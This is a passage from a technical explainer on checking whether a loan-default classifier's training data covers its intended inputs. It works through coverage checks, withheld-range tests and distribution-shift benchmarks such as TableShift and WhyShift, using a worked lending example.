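| Loans above $15,000 to people earning under $30,000 | included, because the lender has dropped its old limit | none |
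| No prediction | income missing or above $500,000 | not applicable |

Under this statement, the classifier has to handle the applicant who earns $400,000, although the records include no similar applicants. The applicant who earns $2 million is referred to a loan officer.

An applicant who gets no prediction can in effect be refused a loan if nobody has time to assess the case. If the lender receives 5,000 applications a year and 2% fall outside the statement of intended inputs, it needs staff for 100 manual assessments. It should also check who these applicants are, since most of them may come from one region or occupation.

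Some combinations are missing from the records because they hardly ever occur. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) gives the example of teenagers with graduate degrees, and relies on a domain expert to decide which gaps to ignore. The expert must not dismiss a combination only because past policy prevented it. The lender has no record of a $50,000 loan to someone earning $22,000, but it will receive such applications now that it has dropped its limit.

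### The applicability domain in toxicology

Chemists already state the intended inputs for some of their models. A quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from its structure. OECD guidance requires QSAR models for regulatory use to have a clearly defined applicability domain, which is the set of chemicals for which the developers consider the model's predictions reliable. Before relying on a prediction, an assessor checks whether the new compound falls inside this domain.

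There is no single agreed method for drawing the boundary. Chemists use feature ranges, convex hulls, distances from the training compounds and density estimates. For linear regression models they often use leverage, which measures how far an input lies from the average training input. With income x as the only feature and n training records, leverage is

h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

A common rule flags any input with more than three times the average leverage. If the lender's 10,000 borrowers have a mean income of $60,000 and a standard deviation of $30,000, the average leverage is 0.0002 and the limit is 0.0006, which corresponds to an income of about $127,000. The rule would flag the applicant on $400,000, whose leverage is 0.013, but also applicants on $130,000, an income within the training range. The lender can use a different boundary and still follow the chemists' procedure,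 in which the developer publishes a boundary with the model and someone checks each new case against it.

### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

A lender that scores individuals in the European Union will also need a clear statement of purpose to comply with the EU AI Act. Annex III classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 10, on data and data governance, among the duties for high-risk systems.

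As adopted in 2024, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must have appropriate statistical properties for the people the system will assess and reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of its use. The provider must identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

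These duties don't apply to credit scoring yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendments also clarify the scope of a grace period in the Act, so a lender with an existing classifier should check whether the grace period applies.

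Article 10 sets no minimum number of examples and prescribes no measure of coverage. A representative dataset can contain very few examples of a small group. If one loan applicant in a thousand belongs to a group, a representative set of 10,000 applicants contains about ten of its members. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes coverage, which counts the examples of each group, from the representation rate, which compares the sizes of the groups. In a dataset of 1,000 men and women, a minimum representation rate of 0.8 requires at least 445 people of each sex, while a coverage threshold of 100 requires only 100 of each.

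### Range checks and counts

The cheapest check compares each value with the training range. It flags an input x if, for some feature j,

xⱼ < minᵢ xᵢⱼ or xⱼ > maxᵢ xᵢⱼ,

where i runs over the training records. For a categorical feature, it flags any category that never occurs in the records.

The percentage of intended inputs that the training range covers depends on how the lender measures it. The range covers 27% of the intended income interval in dollars and 63% on a logarithmic scale. If 3% of expected applicants earn more than $150,000, the range covers 97% of them.

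A single unusual record can make the range check useless. If one past borrower had earned $450,000, the applicant on $400,000 would pass, even though every other borrower earned $150,000 or less. The lender can avoid this by dividing income into bands and counting the records N_b in each band b. A band has too little data if N_b < τ, where τ is a threshold the lender chooses. The same method works for combinations of features. The table below divides the 10,000 loans by income, time in the job and region.

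| Income | Short, urban | Short, rural | Long, urban | Long, rural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $60,000 | 1,900 | 700 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 6,200 |
| $60,000 to $100,000 | 700 | 200 | 1,500 | 600 | 3,000 |
| $100,000 to $150,000 | 176 | 4 | 520 | 100 | 800 |
| Above $150,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 30, counting loans by income alone flags only the top income band, which is empty. The full breakdown also shows that only four loans went to rural borrowers with a high income and a short time in the job.

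### Maximal uncovered patterns

With more features, a full table soon has too many cells to read. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish shorten the list by using patterns. A pattern P gives each feature either a specific value or an X, which matches any value, and its coverage is the number of records that match it:

cov(P) = |{t ∈ D : t matches P}|,

where D is the dataset. Replacing one specific value with an X produces a more general pattern, called a parent. A pattern is uncovered if cov(P) < τ. It is a maximal uncovered pattern if, in addition, every one of its parents has a coverage of at least τ.

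The lender's three features give 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 patterns, because each feature can also take the value X. Ten are uncovered. Nine of these are the pattern (above $150,000, X, X) and its more specific versions. The tenth is ($100,000 to $150,000, short, rural), with four loans. Its parents have 180, 104 and 904 loans and are all covered, so it is maximal too. The lender therefore has two gaps to consider instead of ten.

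Asudeh and colleagues also define the maximum covered level, the largest number of features such that every relevant pattern specifying that many features or fewer has enough examples. The lender's level is 0 because one single-feature pattern, the top income band, has too few examples. If the lender changed its statement so that everyone with an income above $150,000 went to a loan officer, the classifier would no longer need to handle that pattern, and the level would rise to 2 with the same data.

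No algorithm can guarantee to list every maximal uncovered pattern in polynomial time, because the list can be exponentially long. The proof uses a table with n records and n yes/no features, in which record i has a 1 for feature i and 0 for all the others. With n = 20 and a threshold of 11, a pattern that requires a single 1 matches one record, while its parent matches all 20, so there are 20 maximal uncovered patterns of this kind. A pattern that requires zeros for ten features excludes ten records and matches the other ten, one below the threshold. Removing any requirement raises the count to 11, so this pattern is also maximal. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten features. The paper's total for n features, more than 2ⁿ, is too high (2²⁰ is about 1.05 million), but the number does grow exponentially.

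Real tables are usually easier to search, and a search can skip every pattern below one already found to be uncovered. The lender can also limit the search to patterns that specify at most three features. For 20 yes/no features, this leaves 9,920 non-empty patterns out of about 3.5 billion, but the search then misses gaps that involve four or more features.

### Counting neighbours within a radius

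Bands treat incomes of $99,900 and $100,100 as different and incomes of $100,100 and $149,900 as the same. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, avoid the edges by counting the records near each input. They scale each feature to run from 0 to 1 in the training data. An input q is covered if

|{t ∈ D : ‖t − q‖ ≤ ρ}| ≥ k,

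which means that at least k records lie within a distance ρ.

To choose ρ, they suggest imagining n records spread evenly over the scaled space, and making the neighbourhood large enough to hold c·k of them, with c around 2. For d features, this gives

ρ = (1/√π) · (c·k·Γ(d/2 + 1)/n)^(1/d),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. With income and loan amount as the features, k = 30, c = 2 and n = 10,000, ρ is 0.044. This corresponds to about $5,700 of income, or $2,100 of loan amount if the incomes are equal.

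The applicant who earns $22,000 and wants to borrow $50,000 has no neighbours within this radius. A past borrower that close would have needed an income below $28,000 and a loan above $47,000, which the old limit did not allow.

This approach works less well as the number of features grows. For ten features the formula gives ρ = 0.55, so a "neighbour" could differ from the applicant by more than half the training range of income. A smaller radius would leave nearly every applicant uncovered. Irrelevant features worsen the problem by adding distance between borrowers who are similar in every way that affects default.

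The researchers also offer a relative rule, which adjusts ρ until a chosen share of the input space, such as 10%, is uncovered. This finds the places where data are scarcest, but it can't show whether coverage is adequate, because it leaves that share uncovered even in an excellent dataset.

The scaling uses the minimum and maximum of the data, so any income above $150,000 falls outside the 0 to 1 range that a coverage map describes. The lender should therefore run the range check first, or scale income by the intended range. Scaling by the intended range changes the meaning of ρ, because one unit of scaled income is then $480,000 instead of $130,000.

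Asudeh and colleagues tested the effect of a gap using a picture of a cat. They drew about 11,000 random points from the picture, labelled each as cat or background, and removed every point from a patch around one ear. They then trained classifiers to predict a point's label from its position. The best classifier, a decision tree, missed fewer than 5% of the cat points overall but 54% of those in the patch, because it drew the outline straight across the base of the ear. With the missing points restored, the share missed in the patch fell below 2%. In a version that Shahbazi and colleagues describe, the empty patch was far from the outline, and performance in the patch differed from performance across the whole picture by only about four percentage points. A gap is therefore most dangerous where the correct class changes, but the lender cannot know where that happens among people it has never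 lent to.

### Combinatorial coverage

Software testers often check whether a set of tests includes every combination of t settings, since faults may appear only when particular settings occur together. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to training data. The t-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset is the fraction of possible combinations of t values that occur in it.

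To compare two datasets, let S be the set of combinations in the training data and T the set of those in use. The set-difference score is

|T \ S| / |T|,

where T \ S contains the combinations that occur in use but not in training. A score of 0 means that every combination in use also occurs in the training data, and 1 means that none does.

The lender's features have 8 single values: 4 for income, 2 for tenure and 2 for region. These form 20 pairs (8 of income and tenure, 8 of income and region, and 4 of tenure and region) and 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 triples. Suppose every combination occurs among the new applicants, and the training data lack only the income band above $150,000. That band accounts for 1 single value, 4 pairs and 4 triples, so the score is 1/8 for single values, 4/20 for pairs and 4/16 for triples.

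Only four loans combine high income, short tenure and rural region, but the combination counts as present, so the score doesn't reflect how few there are. If the lender required at least 30 loans to count a combination as present, the score for triples would rise to 5/16 and the other scores would stay the same. The score also doesn't depend on how often a combination occurs in use. For single values, it would be 1/8 whether one applicant or half of all applicants earned more than $150,000.

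Cody and colleagues tested how well such scores follow a classifier's accuracy. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: its digit, whether that digit has a closed loop, its average pixel value, and its position on a 25-cell map produced by a second network. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, but the share of new pairs in the rotated images stayed between 0.05 and 0.10. The reverse score, |S \ T| / |S|, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose from 0.04 to 0.28 as accuracy fell.

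The reverse score depends heavily on the number of applicants, so the lender would find it hard to use. The training data contain 16 of the 20 pairs, and a single applicant has only three, so even an ordinary applicant on her own would give a reverse score of at least 13/16.

The original score was more useful for picking out individual images. At 45 degrees, accuracy was 18% on images with at least one new pair and 49% on the rest. However, 83% of the images had no new pair, and these accounted for about three quarters of the errors. The result also depended on the choice of factors. Without the map, the researchers found no correlation between coverage and error. Another factor was the correct digit, which is unknown for an unlabelled image.

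Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, compared the reverse score for correctly and incorrectly classified test rows in six tabular datasets of 178 to 3,810 rows. The gap between the two scores varied widely across datasets and tended to be larger for more accurate classifiers. Group size may explain part of this, because an accurate classifier makes few errors and a small group of rows contains few combinations. The lender should therefore use the score to find missing combinations to investigate, not to forecast accuracy.

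### Convex hulls

The convex hull of the training data is the smallest convex region that contains all the records. With two features, it is the shape that a rubber band would make around the points on a graph. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, measure how far an input x lies from the hull by solving

minimise ‖z − x‖ subject to z = Σαᵢxᵢ, Σαᵢ = 1 and αᵢ ≥ 0.

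Let z be the weighted average of training records that is closest to an input x. If the distance between them is zero, x is inside the convex hull of the training data. Otherwise, the difference between z and x shows which features would have to change to bring the input inside.

A hull check can detect some unfamiliar combinations that a range check misses. For example, the applicant who earns $22,000 and wants $50,000 is outside the hull. But the hull can include regions that contain no data. Suppose one past borrower earned $20,000 and borrowed $15,000, while another earned $30,000 and borrowed $50,000. An applicant who earns $24,000 and wants $29,000 lies on the line between them, so she is inside the hull even though the lender never made a loan like hers. A radius check with ρ = 0.044 would find no past borrowers near her.

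When there are many features, the hull has the opposite problem and excludes almost every new input. This happens because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. In a ball, the outer tenth of the radius contains 19% of the volume in two dimensions and 96% in 30. Most new points therefore fall near the edge, where the records are unlikely to surround them. If there are more features than records, a new point almost never lies inside the hull, as *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes.

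Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, this boundary is about 11 trillion points. The boundary is not a reliable guide to sample size for moderate d. For d = 20 it is only 51 points, but when the researchers reduced a million ImageNet training images to 20 random projections, just 48% of the test images were inside the hull. The figure was 81% for 10 projections and 22% for 30.

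The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing the data. If the lender adds monthly income to a table that already has annual income, this dimension stays the same, because one is a fixed multiple of the other. Adding the logarithm of income, however, would put every applicant whose exact income is missing from the records outside the convex hull, even if hundreds of past borrowers earned within $100 of the same amount. This is because the pairs (income, log income) lie on a curve that bends the same way everywhere, and no point on such a curve is a weighted average of other points on it.

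Balestriero and colleagues call any prediction outside the convex hull of the training data extrapolation. They conclude that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a classifier will generalise, since successful image classifiers work almost entirely outside it. Under Pfister and Bühlmann's definition, however, predicting for new points from the training distribution isn't extrapolation, because those points still lie in the training support.

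Yousefzadeh and Cao recommend reporting hull distances anyway, and their results show that the share of test rows outside the hull doesn't depend only on the number of features. That share was 52% in a census dataset used to predict income and 54% in a credit-risk dataset with 23 features from FICO, a credit-scoring company. It was about 15% in the medical records of American veterans with HIV, which also had 23 features but had about 839,000 training rows.

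The distance to the hull depends on the units of the features. One veteran was 189 units from the hull, close to the average for those outside it. His creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, was 10.9, while that of the nearest point on the hull was 1.1. The published values give a distance of 189 only if every feature keeps its original unit. On that scale, the creatinine gap contributes less than 0.3% of the squared distance and the platelet count contributes 42%, because platelet counts are larger numbers. Missing-value codes can also distort the distance. One applicant in the FICO data has a value of −8 for the fraction of a balance still owed, which is probably a code for missing data, but the calculation treats it as an ordinary number. The lender should scale its features and deal with missing-value codes before it computes any distance.

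### Choosing thresholds and bands

Both papers by Asudeh and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 30 examples, or between 20 and 50, as a rule of thumb from statistics. For the lender, this is low. If the true default rate in a group is 5%, a sample of 30 loans contains no defaults at all 21% of the time. To estimate a rate p with a standard error s, the lender needs about

n = p(1 − p) / s²

loans, or 475 for a 5% rate and a standard error of 1 point. A classifier can manage with fewer in each group if it can rely on neighbouring groups, but only if the risk really does vary smoothly between them.

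The lender should draw its bands from the statement of intended inputs. Quantile bands contain equal numbers of records by design, so they can't reveal a shortage. Four such bands would each hold 2,500 loans, and none would extend beyond $150,000. The lender should also place band edges at the thresholds used in past policy. The lowest income band currently runs up to $60,000. If the lender added loan amount as a feature, large loans to borrowers earning between $30,000 and $60,000 would make that band look covered, even though the data contain no large loans to people earning less than $30,000. An extra edge at $30,000 would reveal the gap.

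The next table shows the results of the checks for four applicants. The counts and the set-difference check use income, tenure and region, while the radius and hull checks use income and loan amount. Suppose that more than 30 past borrowers had an income and loan amount similar to the last applicant's.

| Applicant | Range | Count of at least 30 | New combination | Radius | Hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
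| Earns $400,000, wants $20,000 | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Earns $22,000, wants $50,000 | passes | passes | passes | flagged | flagged |
| Earns $24,000, wants $29,000 | passes | passes | passes | flagged | passes |
| Earns $105,000, wants $10,000, short tenure, rural | passes | flagged | passes | passes | passes |

The range, count and radius checks together would flag all four, though no single check does. All three are simple to compute for 10,000 records.

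An applicant who passes every check can still receive a bad prediction, because the checks use only the features, not the outcomes. They can't detect mislabelled loans, a default rate that has changed since the lender collected its records, or a missing feature that affects the risk. In the criminal-justice data that Asudeh and colleagues studied, a model with more than 75% accuracy overall did worse than random guessing for Hispanic women, a group with too few examples. Counting the examples revealed the shortage, but only measuring accuracy within the group showed how much harm it did.

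## Testing a classifier on ranges withheld from training

Coverage checks identify applicants who resemble few or no past borrowers, but they do not measure how badly a classifier will do on them. Measuring that requires outcomes, and the lender has none for incomes above $150,000. It can simulate the problem with its existing records by training a classifier only on borrowers who earned up to $100,000 and testing it on those who earned more.

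### A withheld-range test on the loan records

The lender sets aside the 800 loans to people with incomes above $100,000 and trains on the other 9,200. The limits for clipping, the averages for scaling and anything else learned from data must come from only those 9,200 loans. Otherwise information about the withheld range leaks into training.

The lender then compares accuracy, AUROC and calibration (the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) on the 800 loans with the results from a random split. The shift gap is the in-distribution performance minus the out-of-distribution performance on the same measure.

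Accuracy can be misleading here. Suppose 24 of the 800 high earners defaulted, a rate of 3%. A rule that predicts repayment for everyone has no skill, yet its accuracy rises from 89% on the full records to 97% on the withheld loans. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of defaulters, but it can fall for a harmless reason. Income helps to separate defaulters from repayers in a random test set, which mixes low and high earners, but it may help less in the withheld set, which contains only high earners.

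A fairer comparison tests both kinds of classifier on the same 800 loans. The lender divides the loans into five groups of 160 and, for each group, trains a new classifier on the other 640 high-income loans plus 8,560 of the rest, again 9,200 in total. Each of the 800 borrowers then has one prediction from a classifier trained on loans to similar people and one from a classifier that was not. Any consistent difference in performance comes from withholding the range.

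To see how errors grow with distance from the training range, the lender can keep the same 800 test loans and lower the upper limit of the training incomes. It uses 6,200 training loans each time to keep the amount of data constant. Suppose it tries a logistic regression and a decision tree, both with income as the only feature, and gets these results.

| Training incomes | Defaults predicted by logistic regression | Defaults predicted by tree | Actual defaults |
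|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 to $60,000 | 23 | 88 | 24 |
| $20,000 to $80,000 | 23 | 64 | 24 |
| $20,000 to $100,000 | 23 | 48 | 24 |

The tree assigns all 800 borrowers the default rate of its highest-income leaf, so it does worse as the training range moves further from their incomes. The logistic regression does well throughout because, in this example, the log-odds of default fall almost linearly with income up to $150,000.

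The 800 loans allow only a rough check. At a default rate of 3%, the standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 800), or 0.6 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about ±1.2 points. The data are compatible with true rates from 1.8% to 4.2%, or about 15 to 33 defaults. This rules out the tree's prediction of 48 defaults, but classifiers that predicted 2% and 4% would both pass. AUROC is even less certain because there are only 24 defaulters. If it is 0.70, a standard approximation gives a margin of about ±0.12.

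Smaller test bands have wider margins of error. If 300 of the 800 borrowers earned more than $120,000 and nine of those 300 defaulted, the margin for that band is ±1.9 points. The lender can use such a band to look for a large error, but not to choose between similar classifiers.

The lender must also avoid adjusting the classifier until it passes the test. Each adjustment uses the withheld outcomes to choose a model, so the test gradually becomes part of training. To prevent this, the lender can choose the settings using loans between $100,000 and $120,000 and keep those above $120,000 for a single final test. The lender would then usually retrain the chosen method on all 10,000 loans. The test measures how well the method extends beyond its training data, but it doesn't directly test the retrained classifier, whose training range now ends at $150,000.

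### Why passing says little about $2 million

The logistic regression and the small ReLU network described earlier give the same predictions up to $150,000, so they score identically on all 800 loans. Their predictions for the two applicants are far apart, but withholding a different part of the records would not reveal this difference either.

The applicants' incomes are also much farther outside the training range than any in the test. The test uses incomes at most $50,000 above the range the classifier was trained on. An income of $400,000 is $250,000 above the highest in the full records, five times as far, and $2 million is 37 times as far. On a logarithmic scale, the ratios are 2.4 and 6.4. To rely on the test at those incomes, the lender would have to assume that the pattern between $100,000 and $150,000 continues at higher incomes, and the test provides no evidence for that.

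A method that fails this test may still be the better one at much higher incomes. The tree fails because risk keeps falling between $100,000 and $150,000. If risk levels off at higher incomes, a tree trained on all the loans could be much more accurate at $400,000 than the logistic regression. The test shows which assumption worked over the range the lender tested. This may justify a small extension, perhaps to $160,000, but not one to $2 million.

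### Groups, periods and gaps inside the range

Future applicants can differ from past borrowers in ways other than income, and the withheld data should reflect the difference the lender expects. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, gives the example of two analysts with the same transaction records. One looks for fraud among past transactions and can use a random split. The other wants to block new fraud, so she should train on earlier transactions and test on later ones.

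A lender that will score next year's applicants should withhold its most recent year of data from training, and one that plans to open branches elsewhere should withhold a whole region. If some borrowers took out several loans, all of a borrower's loans should be on the same side of the split. Otherwise the classifier can score well on the test by recognising borrowers from its training data.

The choice of split can change which model looks best. For two datasets in which rows belong to groups, *Beyond IID* replaced the grouped split with a random one and compared the two rankings of models. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other. If there were no ties, about 26% and 20% of the pairs of models changed order. The effect can therefore be large, though two datasets are too few to show how often it happens.

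The same benchmark found that in-context tabular models ranked worse on datasets with grouped splits, even after adjustment for size and other properties. It found no such effect for splits by time. Several of the researchers develop in-context models, so they had no incentive to find a weakness on grouped data.

A lender that doesn't know which feature to split the data by can try each in turn. *Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning* (2025) divides datasets 80/20 along one feature at a time and applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The paper excludes a dataset if no feature shows a shift. The test can detect differences too small to matter. With 8,000 loans on one side and 2,000 on the other, a gap of about 3.4 percentage points is statistically significant at the 95% confidence level. So the lender still has to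 measure how the classifier performs on the withheld part.

Gaps can also lie inside the range of every feature. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) created such gaps by removing connected regions from the interior of datasets. An evolutionary search moved and reshaped each region so that a nearest-neighbour or support vector model trained on the remaining data would perform as poorly as possible there.

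Dimitriadis and colleagues then compared boosted trees with a model that adds up smooth curves for single features and smooth surfaces for pairs. They measured performance by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. On 18 of 22 datasets, R² fell less for the smooth model than for the trees between ordinary test data and the removed regions. The average advantage was 0.25, but it falls to 0.10 without two of the datasets. All 22 datasets have numerical outcomes. They also left out 13 datasets on which both models failed completely in the removed regions, so the comparison doesn't show how often either model predicts well in such regions.

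The lender has such a gap because it never lent more than $15,000 to anyone earning under $30,000. It can imitate the gap by withholding from training all loans above $30,000 to people who earned between $30,000 and $45,000. The training data would still contain large loans to richer borrowers and smaller loans to people in that income band. If the classifier predicts too few defaults on the withheld loans, the lender also has reason to distrust the classifier's predictions for large loans to people earning under $30,000.

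### More rows of the same kind

*TabularMath* shows that collecting more data can do little to improve a poor result on a withheld range if the new rows come from the same range as the old ones. Its 114 tasks derive from mathematical word problems, 100 from GSM8K, a school-level collection, and 14 from AIME, an American competition. For each problem, a language model wrote one program to generate new inputs and another to compute the answer. Together the programs produced a table of 2,048 rows, in which the input columns determine the answer without noise. One illustrative rule computes a price as p(1 − d)(1 + t), where p is the base price, d the discount and t the tax rate, so a $125 item with a 20% discount and 8% tax costs $108.

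The out-of-distribution split sorts the rows by their answers and withholds the top 20%, which leaves 102 of 128 rows for training and 26 for testing. On the GSM8K tasks, 96% of the test answers were above every training answer, but 82% of the test rows had all their original quantities inside the training ranges. The split therefore mainly tests whether a model can predict larger outputs, whereas the lender's test withholds larger inputs.

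A prediction counts as correct if it equals the true answer after rounding to the nearest whole number. The table gives the accuracy of TabPFN v2.5 on the 100 GSM8K tasks.

| Rows, including test rows | Random split | Out-of-distribution split |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16.0% | 3.0% |
| 128 | 39.5% | 7.8% |
| 2,048 | 62.0% | 8.2% |

Accuracy on the out-of-distribution split peaked at 10.5% with 512 rows. Between 128 and 2,048 rows, it rose by 0.4 percentage points (95% interval −3.4 to 3.9), while accuracy on the random split rose by 22.5 points. A developer who looked only at random splits would have concluded that extra data were solving the problem.

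The choice of measure also mattered. With 128 rows, TabPFN's median R² on the out-of-distribution split was 0.76, which suggests that its predictions followed the trend, but it gave no correct answers in 70 of the 100 tasks. A loan classifier would have a similar problem if it ranked high earners correctly but predicted only a tenth as many defaults among them as occur.

In most of these tasks, the training rows contained enough information to find the rule. PySR, a program that searches for short formulas, answered 76.1% of the out-of-distribution questions correctly and every question in 72 of the 100 tasks. Its job was easier in one respect, because it received only the original quantities, while TabPFN also received derived columns and had about 45 columns on average. PySR's success also depends on the assumption that a short formula generated the data. On the competition problems, where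 that assumption is less useful, PySR was right only 15.7% of the time.

All the tasks predict numbers rather than classes, and an exact rule determines every answer, whereas loan defaults are partly random. The percentages therefore don't transfer to the lender's classifier, but the result shows that accuracy on a random split can rise a lot while accuracy beyond the training range hardly changes.

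### TableShift and WhyShift

Two benchmarks from 2023 test classifiers on real differences between groups and places. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) assembles 15 two-class tasks and, in each, withholds groups defined by one variable, such as region or type of insurance. It compares 19 methods, allowing each up to 100 tuning trials and selecting settings by accuracy on validation data from the training groups. The next table gives the drop in accuracy for the best-tuned boosted trees on six of the tasks.

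| Prediction | Variable that defines the withheld group | Shift gap in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home equity credit line | Outside estimate of risk | 22.6 |
| Person has public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| Person voted in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
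| Worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

The gaps vary so much that an average would be of little use to the lender. Such losses are also less common than these results suggest, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which well-tuned models had a statistically significant gap.

Across all tasks and methods, accuracy outside the training groups rose roughly linearly with accuracy inside them (correlation 0.81). No method consistently beat the standard boosted-tree programs XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, even among methods designed for shifts. Those methods include distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimises the worst error over a set of distributions close to the training data, and domain generalization, which looks for rules that work equally well in several training groups. They tended to narrow the gap between the two accuracies by doing worse on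 familiar groups, not by doing better on new ones, so a smaller gap is an improvement only if accuracy on new groups also rises.

The size of the gap correlated with the change in the mix of outcomes, at about 0.7. In-distribution accuracy and the change in the outcome mix together explained 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy. The lender couldn't use this relationship to forecast accuracy, because it would first need to know the default rate among its new applicants.

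WhyShift, the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, is less reassuring. It trained more than 86,000 configurations of 22 methods on census and traffic data, and most of the large losses came mainly from relation shift, as described earlier. For each selected pair of populations, it also plotted accuracy in the target population against accuracy in the source population. A straight line explained 84% of the variation for an artificial covariate shift from younger to older people, but only 19% for income prediction in California and Puerto Rico, and 4% for accident severity in California and Oregon.

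The results disagree partly because the correlation in TableShift combines different tasks. Some tasks are easier than others for every method, both inside and outside the training groups, and this alone produces an upward trend. The lender is choosing a method for a single task, so the comparisons within pairs are closer to its decision. They suggest that the best classifier on a random split may not be the best one after a strong relation shift.

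The two benchmarks' results are more alike for robust training. In WhyShift, tree ensembles were competitive in six of seven selected comparisons, but lost about as much accuracy between populations as other methods. DRO's results depended heavily on its settings, and methods for imbalanced data did no better than XGBoost on its own. A later revision of the study, *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), covers 60,000 configurations. In it, robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones, and the underlying model and its settings mattered more than the set of distributions DRO protects against.

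Choosing settings with a small labelled sample from the target population substantially improved both DRO and tree ensembles in the test on Puerto Rico. Even a few hundred known outcomes from a new group may therefore help the lender more than a special training method, provided the lender keeps other outcomes from that group for the final test.

### In-context models on three datasets

TableShift predates most in-context tabular models. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (July 2026), Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine of these models on three TableShift datasets, which cover home equity credit, voting and lead levels in children's blood. They used the default settings, with the original training rows as the labelled table, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The reported shift gaps ranged from 0.003 to 0.060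 AUROC. Models with a higher AUROC on familiar groups also tended to have a higher AUROC on the withheld groups.

This is a small study, and two of the nine models have no results for voting because they needed too much computing power. Its conclusions are also inconsistent with its results. Losses were largest for blood lead, where the split is by household poverty, yet the paper concludes that the most relevant kind of shift is a change in the outcome mix, which it associates with the credit data. It also says that every model does worse under shift, but its summary of the gaps includes negative values, which mean an improvement.

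Sampling error may explain some of the differences. The credit data have only 278 in-distribution test rows. Even if half of those borrowers repaid, the 95% margin for an AUROC of 0.72 would be about ±0.06, as large as the largest gap in the study. The comparison of pretraining data is also unreliable because Loza and colleagues class TabPFN v2 as pretrained on real tables, although its developers used synthetic ones.

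The choice of measure can still matter a lot, as the credit data show. In TableShift, boosted trees lost 22.6 points of accuracy on the withheld credit group, while no in-context model in the later study lost more than 0.060 AUROC on any dataset. These results aren't directly comparable because the models differ, but accuracy depends on the mix of outcomes and the cut-off in a way that AUROC does not. A lender could see a large fall in accuracy even if the classifier still ranked new applicants almost as well as the old ones. Recalibrating the probabilities or moving the cut-off might then be enough.

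### Coverage failure or relation shift

A classifier can do badly on a withheld group because its training data had too few examples of certain inputs (a coverage failure) or because inputs relate to outcomes differently in that group (relation shift). To tell these causes apart, the lender should compare outcomes for people with similar features in the withheld group and the training group.

Suppose the lender trains on its 7,196 urban loans and finds that the classifier predicts too few defaults among the 2,804 rural ones. The records contain 1,500 urban and 600 rural loans to borrowers who earn $60,000 to $100,000 and have been in their jobs a long time. If 105 of these urban borrowers (7%) and 72 of the rural ones (12%) defaulted, the difference is five percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±2.9. The relation between the recorded features and default is different for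 rural borrowers. A shortage of urban examples can't explain the gap, because 1,500 loans are enough to estimate the urban rate well.

Now suppose the rates match wherever the groups overlap, and the errors are concentrated among farmers, who are rare in the urban records. This points to a coverage failure, although the lender has too few urban farmers for comparison to rule out relation shift among farmers. The same limit applies to the test on the withheld income range. Borrowers above and below $100,000 have no incomes in common, so the test measures how well the classifier extends a pattern but can't show whether the pattern differs between the two groups.

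With many features, the lender can't compare every combination by hand. Liu and colleagues build on the comparison over shared inputs by Cai and colleagues. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of input x in the two populations, the comparison gives x a weight proportional to

p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The formula gives zero weight if either population lacks the input and little weight if either has very little of it. Borrowers with a middle income and a long time in the job account for 20.8% of the urban loans and 21.4% of the rural ones, so this combination gets a weight of 10.6%. Those with an income of $100,000 to $150,000 and a short time in the job account for 2.4% of the urban loans and 0.14% of the rural ones (only four loans). This combination gets a weight of 0.13%, about one-eightieth of the first.

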